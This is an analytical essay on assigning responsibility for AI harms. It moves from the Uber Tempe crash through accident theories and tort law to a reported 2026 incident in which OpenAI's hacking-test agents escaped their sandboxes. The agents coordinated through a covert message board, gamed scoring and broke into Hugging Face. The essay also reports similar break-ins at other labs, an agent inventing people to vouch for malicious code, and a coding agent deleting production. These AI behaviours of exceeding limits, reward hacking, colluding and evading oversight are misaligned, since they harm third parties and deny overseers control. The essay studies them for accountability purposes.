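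Vasquez's first place in the ranking is harder to explain. By the investigators' estimates, Herzberg would probably have lived if either Vasquez had been watching the road or the Volvo's braking had been on. Vasquez's inattention and the disabled braking are then both but-for causes, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. Halpern and Hitchcock's idea of normality explains the ranking better. Vasquez broke a company rule and arguably an Arizona law against watching a screen while driving. Uber broke no federal vehicle standard when it switched off the Volvo's braking, because no standard required that equipment.

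The recommendations are a better guide to where investigators thought they could prevent the next death. The NTSB made six, none of which concerned Vasquez. It addressed two to the federal road safety regulator, asking it to make safety reports compulsory and evaluate them, and two to Arizona, asking it to require applications and have experts review them. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish building a safety management system.

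### The criminal case

The local prosecutor had a prior working relationship with Uber, so a neighbouring county reviewed the case. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to the local prosecutor, since clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain its decision further.

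Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15, a local television station. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The conviction can become a misdemeanor if she completes probation.

So investigators and prosecutors both put Vasquez first but disagreed about everyone else. Without the prosecutors' reasons, any explanation is partly a guess, but the two bodies were answering different questions. A prosecutor has to show that a particular defendant's conduct met the definition of a crime. Vasquez's conduct was caught on video in the minutes before the death, while Uber's was a series of decisions that different people made over many months, most of them probably legal individually. The NTSB has no power to determine anyone's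 liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. Its job is to find whatever could help prevent another crash, whether or not it was a crime.

### Layers of defence

Accident researchers have several models for choosing which decisions to examine. The best known comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, mistakes by people at the scene, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may go unnoticed for years.

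In Tempe, Vasquez made the active failure and Uber created the latent conditions, several of which removed a layer of protection. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log what the system did. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also the safety manager.

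The usual advice from Reason's model is to restore missing safeguards and fix weak ones. Uber did much of this after the crash. It put two people back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

The picture can mislead if we assume that the slices fail independently. Suppose the software mishandles one dangerous crossing in a thousand, and an alert operator misses one in fifty of those. Then one dangerous crossing in 50,000 gets past both. If the operator looks at a phone for a third of the time and misses everything then, the figure is about one in 2,900. Better software can make the operator less attentive. Research that the NTSB cites found that people monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails, an effect called automation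 complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, thought that Uber's managers had also become complacent when they removed the second person because testing was going well.

This bears on the claim that people who dislike what an AI is doing can turn it off. A touch on the brake would have given Vasquez control of the car, and Uber was paying her to be ready to brake. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, so human supervision may well have prevented other crashes that nobody investigated. But an analyst who counts supervision as a safeguard should ask how often the supervisor will be paying attention after months without an incident.

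### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about adding safeguards. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems have complex interactions, in which small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. They also have tight coupling, in which one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene.

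The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is his classic case. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* how maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water and a relief valve then jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered. Operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

The Tempe car was tightly coupled. Uber's system left Vasquez about a second to deal with an emergency, without indicating that there was one. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic braking because it interfered with another safety system, which supports Perrow's warning that extra safety devices add complexity. But the accident was not especially hard to foresee. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and operators told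 investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers. Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable." Perrow kept the term "system accident" for unexpected interactions between failures, and much of what went wrong in Tempe was simpler than that.

Perrow's remedy would be to simplify the system or slow it down. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which gave both the software and the operator more time to react. Perrow thought society should give up technologies that could cause catastrophes and that nobody could make simple or slow enough, including nuclear power. Critics object that his theory can't be used to predict when an accident will happen, and that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few accidents.

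### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from the fact that an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Uber's system reported no sensor failures on the night of the crash, and its one-second delay worked as specified. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Each level, from the software up to the legislature, has to enforce limits on the level below. Doing so requires an accurate picture of what is happening there and feedback to keep that picture up to date.

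Run on Tempe, the model turns up the same kind of failure at every level:

- The software had a wrong picture of Herzberg.
- Vasquez seems to have had a wrong picture of the software, which she trusted to handle the road, and it gave her no warning until it was too late.
- Uber's managers could have learned about phone use from the cameras. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, but they usually checked footage only after somebody reported a problem.
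- Arizona asked for no application when an operator was on board, so it had no safety plan to examine.
- The federal regulator invited companies to send in safety reports and did not evaluate the ones it got. Only 16 had sent one by late 2019, while California alone had approved 62 companies to test.

Uber had also designed the system to leave the worst emergencies to Vasquez, who was relying on it to do the driving.

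Leveson's model would recommend repairing the feedback at each level, for example by warning the operator as soon as the software loses track of what an object is. The agency's recommendations to Arizona and the federal regulator fit this model better than Reason's or Perrow's, since both concern the information a regulator receives. The model's weakness is that almost any accident looks like a failure of control in hindsight, so it produces a long list of things to fix without showing which matter most.

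### The wrong person to blame, or nobody

None of these models is meant to assign blame, but people assign it anyway, and Elish worries that they will blame the wrong person. Her term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation. At Three Mile Island, early headlines blamed human error, although the control room's design had misled the operators. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. Elish was writing before prosecutors charged Vasquez.

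The philosopher Andreas Matthias had the opposite worry, that there would be nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. In one of his examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings in response to traffic in the building. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument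 about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon commits a war crime, neither its programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine can fairly be blamed, and that armies therefore should not use one.

The main objection to the responsibility gap is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular instance. People at Uber could predict that the software would sometimes misread a pedestrian and that an operator would sometimes be looking at a phone, even if nobody there could have predicted that the software would label Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Matthias half concedes the point in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without adequate warning of the dangers. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which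 suggests that he no longer sees it as purely a puzzle about learning machines. Some gap may remain where everybody took reasonable care and harm followed anyway, but that also happens with ordinary accidents, and Matthias notes that society then spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

The term "moral crumple zone" implies that Vasquez had less control in Tempe than she did. She was an experienced operator with a clear view of the road, and she was breaking a rule she knew about. The term is more useful for criticizing how others escaped blame. Several parties can each bear full responsibility, so Vasquez's responsibility gave prosecutors no reason to stop examining Uber's. Elish also accepts that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly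 because months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The two worries are connected, because when a harm seems to be nobody's fault, people who want an answer may blame whoever was closest. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) find this pattern in a case from December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service, deleted the whole production environment and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may be a fair account of one cause, but Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve such changes, and had never extended it to changes an agent might decide to make.

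Medsker and Virmani think Elish's idea also leaves out the work operators do when nothing goes wrong. People who quietly correct a system's mistakes make it look more reliable than it is, and the system gets the credit. They argue that a human check is real only if the person gets an explanation of what the system proposes, enough time to judge it, and the power to stop it. Vasquez had the power to stop the car, but she got no explanation and had almost no time after the alarm.

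### Whether systems analysis lets people off

Critics of Reason, Perrow and Leveson often object that blaming the system means blaming no one. This objection has some merit. The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture," which nobody can prosecute or fire. Investigators leave names out because employees who expect punishment tend to stop talking, but this can keep senior people anonymous while newspapers name the operator.

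The Yavapai County Attorney cleared Uber over the Tempe death eight months before the agency adopted its findings, so the agency's systems analysis was not the reason. The investigation made it easier to hold people to account, because it identified particular decisions, such as switching off the Volvo's braking and removing the second operator. A court, a board of directors or a journalist could ask who at Uber made each one and what they knew.

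Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that criticism of individual AI users crowds out pressure on companies and governments, though the paper does not excuse misuse. Their evidence comes largely from debates about climate change. The Tempe crash supports their argument only in part. While Vasquez was under investigation, Uber reorganised its safety work and Pennsylvania wrote new testing guidance with the crash in mind. But Arizona had not changed its requirements by November 2019.

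### From one death to a catastrophe

Much of this applies to larger harms. An AI system that runs a power grid will also have supervisors who grow complacent, managers who remove safeguards after a good year, and regulators who learn only what companies choose to tell them. Uber gave its system more freedom as the system seemed more reliable, much as defenders of the delegated access version expect, but the company was more confident than its evidence justified.

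Learning from repeated accidents carries over to catastrophes much less well. Road and air travel became safer partly because investigators could study one crash after another and change the rules each time. A catastrophe could be too large to learn from in this way, or could destroy the records and institutions that an investigation needs. Smaller accidents may not give enough warning either. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had a test car hit a pedestrian, so the record would have taught an engineer little about that risk.

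Reason's model also assumes that the holes in the defences line up by chance. That fits the Tempe crash, since the car was not trying to get past Vasquez or the Volvo's brakes. An AI agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, is much more likely to get past all the defences than an engineer would calculate from how often each one fails by accident.

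## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skill. The two long accounts of the event are a technical report by OpenAI, which built the agents and ran the test, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's report is the best source for dates and for what staff decided, though the company has an interest in how the event looks. The METR investigation was carried out by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI to read most of them, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable. OpenAI could redact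 their findings, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards and training methods.

### A test without the usual safeguards

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task identifies a flaw in a piece of software, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag," as proof. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sold to customers, and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

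OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards. Its products have instructions to stay within bounds and filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and some use a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, and filters would have hidden that.

Instead, OpenAI isolated each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through an internal service running Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. Many agents shared this service, and it became their way out of the sandbox.

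### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came during training. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get online through the shared service and failed. Within days, other agents were using the service to leave notes for one another, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the notes and the unapproved internet access.

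A month later the agents were still using the service in this way. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. They saw the agents using it as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

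The agents kept going for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on July 4. On July 5, staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of July 6, they had blocked the routes they knew about and told JFrog about the flaw. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen them do it about six weeks earlier. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

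### The intrusion

On July 8, agents found a new way to leave messages and a different flaw in JFrog's software that let them reach the internet. OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use. METR counts about 1,200 agents on the new board, where they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have produced the right answer to any task. They did not do so because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI had never put that check in place.

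The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a scorer that would have accepted their answers. Some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of other runs, which could show how the scoring worked. On July 10, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and shared them on the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR thinks they were more interested in the scoring, since many had already decided that their tasks had no solution.

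The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because it would help the group cheat. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off on July 13. Many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name its operator. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

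On July 19, OpenAI's staff learned that something was wrong on their side, because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems and set off an alarm. On July 20, they connected this to the attack on Hugging Face, which had been over for a week.

### What other parties contributed

JFrog supplied flawed software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the release notes for JFrog's update list eight flaws and credit OpenAI with reporting all of them. Hugging Face had flaws of its own, and its users had left credentials where anybody could find them, including 14 in one public dataset. A user of another online service had also exposed credentials, and the agents used that account to store their tools and data. A customer of the cloud company Modal ran an application that required no login, and the agents sent traffic through it. The creators of ExploitGym had included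 tasks that nobody can solve, which is easy to do by accident because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be used in an attack.

All of these people and companies were human enablers, though few of them could have known the test was running. Most of their mistakes were ones that thousands of other companies and users also make.

### Changing one factor at a time

The but-for test gives very different results for different factors. The answers below are estimates, because nobody can rerun July 2026.

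| If only this had been different | Would it have prevented the attack? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not restart the tests on July 7 | Yes, at least until a later restart | High |
| The sandboxes had no shared service connected to the outside | Yes | Fairly high |
| OpenAI acted on what its team saw in late May | Probably | Moderate |
| ExploitGym had no impossible tasks | Probably | Moderate |
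| The agents had the safeguards of a public product | Probably, or the attack would have been much smaller | Moderate |
| On-call staff stopped the run on June 27 | Probably not | Low |
| JFrog's software lacked the flaw that agents used in July | Unclear | Low |
| One Hugging Face user had kept a credential private | No | Fairly high |
| One agent had refused to join | No | Fairly high |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after the restart, so without the restart there would have been no attack that week. A longer pause would not have been enough to prevent an attack without better isolation. The repairs of July 5 and 6 closed only the routes that staff had discovered, and agents had a new one within two days. After July 20, OpenAI blocked outbound connections from the test environment and then removed the shared service from it. If it had done this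 on July 5, the agents would have lost the route they used. They might still have found another, since they had already found several that nobody expected.

The run that staff decided to leave alone on June 27 was not the one that attacked Hugging Face, though that decision looks worst in hindsight and features prominently in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Stopping the run would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had then investigated and reacted more strongly than it did on July 5. That day, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service, and it restarted the tests two days later.

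The late-May warning may have mattered more because it came while OpenAI was still training its models. Closing the message board then could have kept the research model from learning to use one. But a repair as narrow as the one in July would probably have achieved little.

The evidence about impossible tasks is fairly strong. The test in OpenAI's runs had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

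After the attack, OpenAI tested the instructions and software that surround its public models and found that these safeguards cut the rate at which agents broke into off-limits systems by more than a factor of 100. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might still have been enough, because a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, but they would have had far less help. Instructions to stay within bounds would probably have interfered less with the test than filters, so OpenAI could have kept them.

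No single credential or agent made much difference. One place held 14 credentials, and agents had found six others elsewhere in May. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the 700 agents has a very low degree of responsibility, because hundreds of others would have had to refuse before its refusal mattered.

But the agents were less independent than voters in an election, because most of them were copies of one model. One change in that model's training could have changed what nearly all of them did. The training, like the missing rule in the example of the two contractors, can therefore have a high degree of responsibility even though each agent's is tiny.

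### Explanations from OpenAI, the UN panel and its critics

OpenAI describes the attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario," in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. It also admits that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that agents had probed off-limits systems increasingly often as training went on. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

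These findings make it hard to call the attack an "outlier". If training was strengthening the behaviour, some incident was fairly likely, even if nobody could have predicted this one. OpenAI has a stronger argument when it points out that its public products have safeguards that the test lacked.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to assess AI, devoted its first brief to the attack. The brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions that were all present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson." The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety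 instructions and hide what they do.

These two lessons are compatible. The goal and the capability came from the model, the environment came from the developer and the infrastructure, and the attack needed all three. The attack counts as only a temporary loss of control. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for many days, mainly because it did not know what they were doing, and it stopped the tests within about a day of finding out. The panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability for anything worse.

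Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this framing. They think the panel turned a familiar failure of security and oversight into a technical mystery about machines, and so shifted blame from the company to the model. They say corporate misconduct is already reason enough to act, and that legal liability is a better remedy than alignment research. They also object to the panel's statement that agents "willingly" took risks for the group. They argue that the text a model generates about its reasons is only a plausible continuation of its training data and the input it received.

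They are right that the agents' conduct does not excuse OpenAI's. Staff chose to run the test without safeguards, to let it continue on June 27 and to restart it on July 7. But the panel does not deny this, and holding OpenAI liable would not by itself show engineers how to stop the next model from doing the same. Liability, which the lawsuits over the attack will test, gives a company a reason to look for a way to do so, but a weaker one when a catastrophe would be too large for any company to pay for.

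### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

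Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5, according to a letter to the company from US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A spokesperson for Irregular said the fault was the same as in Anthropic's tests (Security Affairs, *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*).

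Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again in tests that Irregular was running. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped each time it recognised that the company was real. Google had known about the break-ins since July. In a later post, Willison (2026) quotes Google's explanation that the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped.

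Three of the four developers with this kind of problem used the same contractor, Irregular, whose environments had the same fault. There were therefore closer to two separate human failures than four, and the number of developers affected doesn't rule out a careless company as the explanation. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how the tests would run.

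The models' behaviour is stronger evidence of a shared problem. Four companies trained them separately, but all the models attacked real systems when they had a hacking task and a way onto the internet, and only some of them stopped.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that involved neither a faulty sandbox nor Irregular. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. One of the project's human maintainers refused the code.

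In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made it look as if the task could only be completed by breaking the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but does "not fully explain" it, because agents in other runs did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

OpenAI's carelessness explains why its agents reached Hugging Face, but not why other developers' models behaved in similar ways. That similarity more likely comes from practices the developers share, such as testing without safeguards and training models to finish a task by whatever means earn a reward. The risk is only partly structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since any of these companies could have made its own tests much safer by isolating them properly. The incidents are weak evidence about ordinary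 use, because people had told all of these agents to hack something.

### Did the system do what it was built to do?

Tucker and colleagues write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do." They argue that a harmful shortcut becomes the logical route when developers give an agent a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and leave the rules unenforced. This is the "mere tool" version of the "cannot act alone" objection.

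The claim is false if it is about what OpenAI's engineers intended. They wanted each agent to work alone in its sandbox on the flaw it had been given. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas Uber's staff had written the rule that delayed the brakes in Tempe. OpenAI had to search records of millions of earlier runs to find out where the behaviour came from.

The claim could also mean only that the software did not malfunction. That is true, but it would still have been true if every agent had stayed in its sandbox, so it cannot explain why they left.

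It is more plausible that the system did what its training had rewarded. This explains much of the agents' behavior, since OpenAI had rewarded shortcuts and the agents looked for them. But it does not explain the attack on Hugging Face, which gained the agents nothing because they already had flags that the scorer would have accepted. A fixed goal also would not obviously lead an agent to sacrifice its own run for the others. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate from training that rewarded working with other agents.

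That explanation still starts with people, but it ends with 700 agents doing something nobody had asked for or wanted. Anyone who uses the mere tool version to argue that the risk is lower has to show that this will not happen. If the attack followed from how OpenAI trained the model, training other models the same way could produce more attacks.

Experiments at Anthropic help separate the model's contribution from that of its environment. The company recreated a misconfigured hacking test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models behaved harmfully in about 30 percent. The test contained the same human errors each time, so the difference came from the models. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the rates could differ on the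 real internet.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, having found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and pursued the task recklessly. It could not trace these faults to a single cause in training. It still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned.

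This reassessment supports Tucker and colleagues on one point. Anthropic regrets treating what Claude wrote about being in a simulation as evidence of what Claude believed. It then tested the model's behavior instead, by rerunning parts of the incident with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. The case that the model was at fault therefore does not depend on taking its written reasoning at face value.

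The attack is also a problem for the delegated access version of the objection, which relies on people withholding power. OpenAI had withheld internet access from its agents, and Hugging Face had never given them any access. A defender could reply that OpenAI did give the agents a lot, including a shared service connected to the outside and a test without safeguards, and that a properly isolated sandbox would have contained them. That is probably true of these models, but relying on isolation means that every developer has to get it right in every such test, including the first tests of a new model, when nobody yet knows what it can do.

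## The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack: cause in tort law

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim against OpenAI, but it had not sued by the autumn of 2026. A nonprofit group sued in September, and California's attorney general sued in November. Both accuse OpenAI of unfair business practices, not negligence, which is the usual claim of people harmed by someone's carelessness. Negligence is still the place to start, because judges have worked out most of tort law's rules about causation in negligence cases and the victims of a future AI accident would probably sue for it.

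### The steps of a negligence claim

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence.

Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of reasonable care. An article in *Lawfare* explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The duty mainly protects people's bodies and property, and courts are more reluctant to extend it to purely financial losses. That could weaken Hugging Face's case if most of its losses were staff time and investigators' fees. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, thinks courts should extend the duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, which would surely include breaking into a company's servers.

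Breach means that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have. Judges sometimes use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. If a better sandbox would have cost $1 million and removed a 5 percent chance of a $50 million loss, leaving it out was careless, because the expected loss was $2.5 million, more than the sandbox would have cost. Such figures are rarely available in real cases. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that the industry has not yet settled what reasonable safety practice is. Hugging Face also could not use OpenAI's removal of the shared service after the attack to prove carelessness. California's rules of evidence exclude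 later repairs for that purpose, so that defendants are not afraid to make them.

Courts decide factual cause with the but-for test. California courts instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which usually gives the same result. A plaintiff does not have to explain why a model produced a particular command. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars nonetheless assume AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary ideas of causation.

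The plaintiff must show that the carelessness itself caused the harm. If the agents would have escaped from a well-built sandbox too, then the bad sandbox did not cause the loss, although the test did. Oddly, this could help developers of more capable systems, who could argue that no reasonable precaution would have contained their AI. The plaintiff would then have to show that running the test at all was careless.

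The last element, damage, requires a real loss. If an AI is about to shut down a hospital and a nurse stops it by pulling out a cable, the patients have no claim in negligence.

### Foreseeable harm by an unforeseeable route

Proximate cause is the element most likely to matter when an AI does something nobody expected. The classic American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, from 1928. Railroad guards helped a man climb onto a moving train, and his package fell. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales many feet away fell over and hurt a passenger, Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her four to three. Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the guards could not have known their clumsiness endangered her, so they had no duty to her. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the public at large. He admitted that courts must stop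 tracing consequences somewhere, and that they choose where for practical reasons.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, has a clearer rule. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. If a man hands a loaded shotgun to a child, and she drops it and breaks her toe, he isn't liable for the injury. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, but the gun's weight is what broke her toe.

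Under this rule, a defendant can be liable even if the harm comes about in a very strange way. In *United Novelty v. Daniels*, a 1949 Mississippi case, an employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back to the machine, which exploded and killed the employee. The employer was liable because an explosion was the obvious danger of using gasoline near a flame.

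As in the rat case, it should usually matter little that nobody foresaw the AI's method. OpenAI removed safeguards from agents it had told to hack, and connected them to a service that gave them a way out. The obvious danger was that they would break into somebody's computers. Liability shouldn't require anyone to have predicted the message board or the choice of Hugging Face.

A harder case would be one where a travel company's booking agent broke into a hospital's network to find out when a customer would be discharged, and shut down the intensive care unit. The agent's worst previous mistake had been reserving the wrong hotel. If the company had been careless only about wrong bookings, a court could find it not liable for the deaths. The families would argue that, after the incidents of 2026, a break-in is a known risk of any capable agent with internet access. Each public incident makes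 it harder for the next company to argue that a similar one was unforeseeable.

Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the risk, as two British cases show. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a lamp that fell in caused an explosion that burned a boy. The workmen's employer was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted and burned a man nearby. He lost because the court treated an eruption as a different kind of danger from a splash. A plaintiff in an AI case will describe the risk broadly, as "unauthorised access to other people's computers," and the defendant will describe it much more narrowly.

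Foreseeability also limits what counts as a superseding cause, a later act that ends an earlier party's liability. The usual example is another person's deliberate crime, which matters most when people direct the AI's attack. No person chose to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that there was a superseding cause only if a court treated the agents' choices like a person's.

### The nonprofit's suit

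Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. It is not seeking damages.

LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. LASST also accuses the company of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant," according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws.

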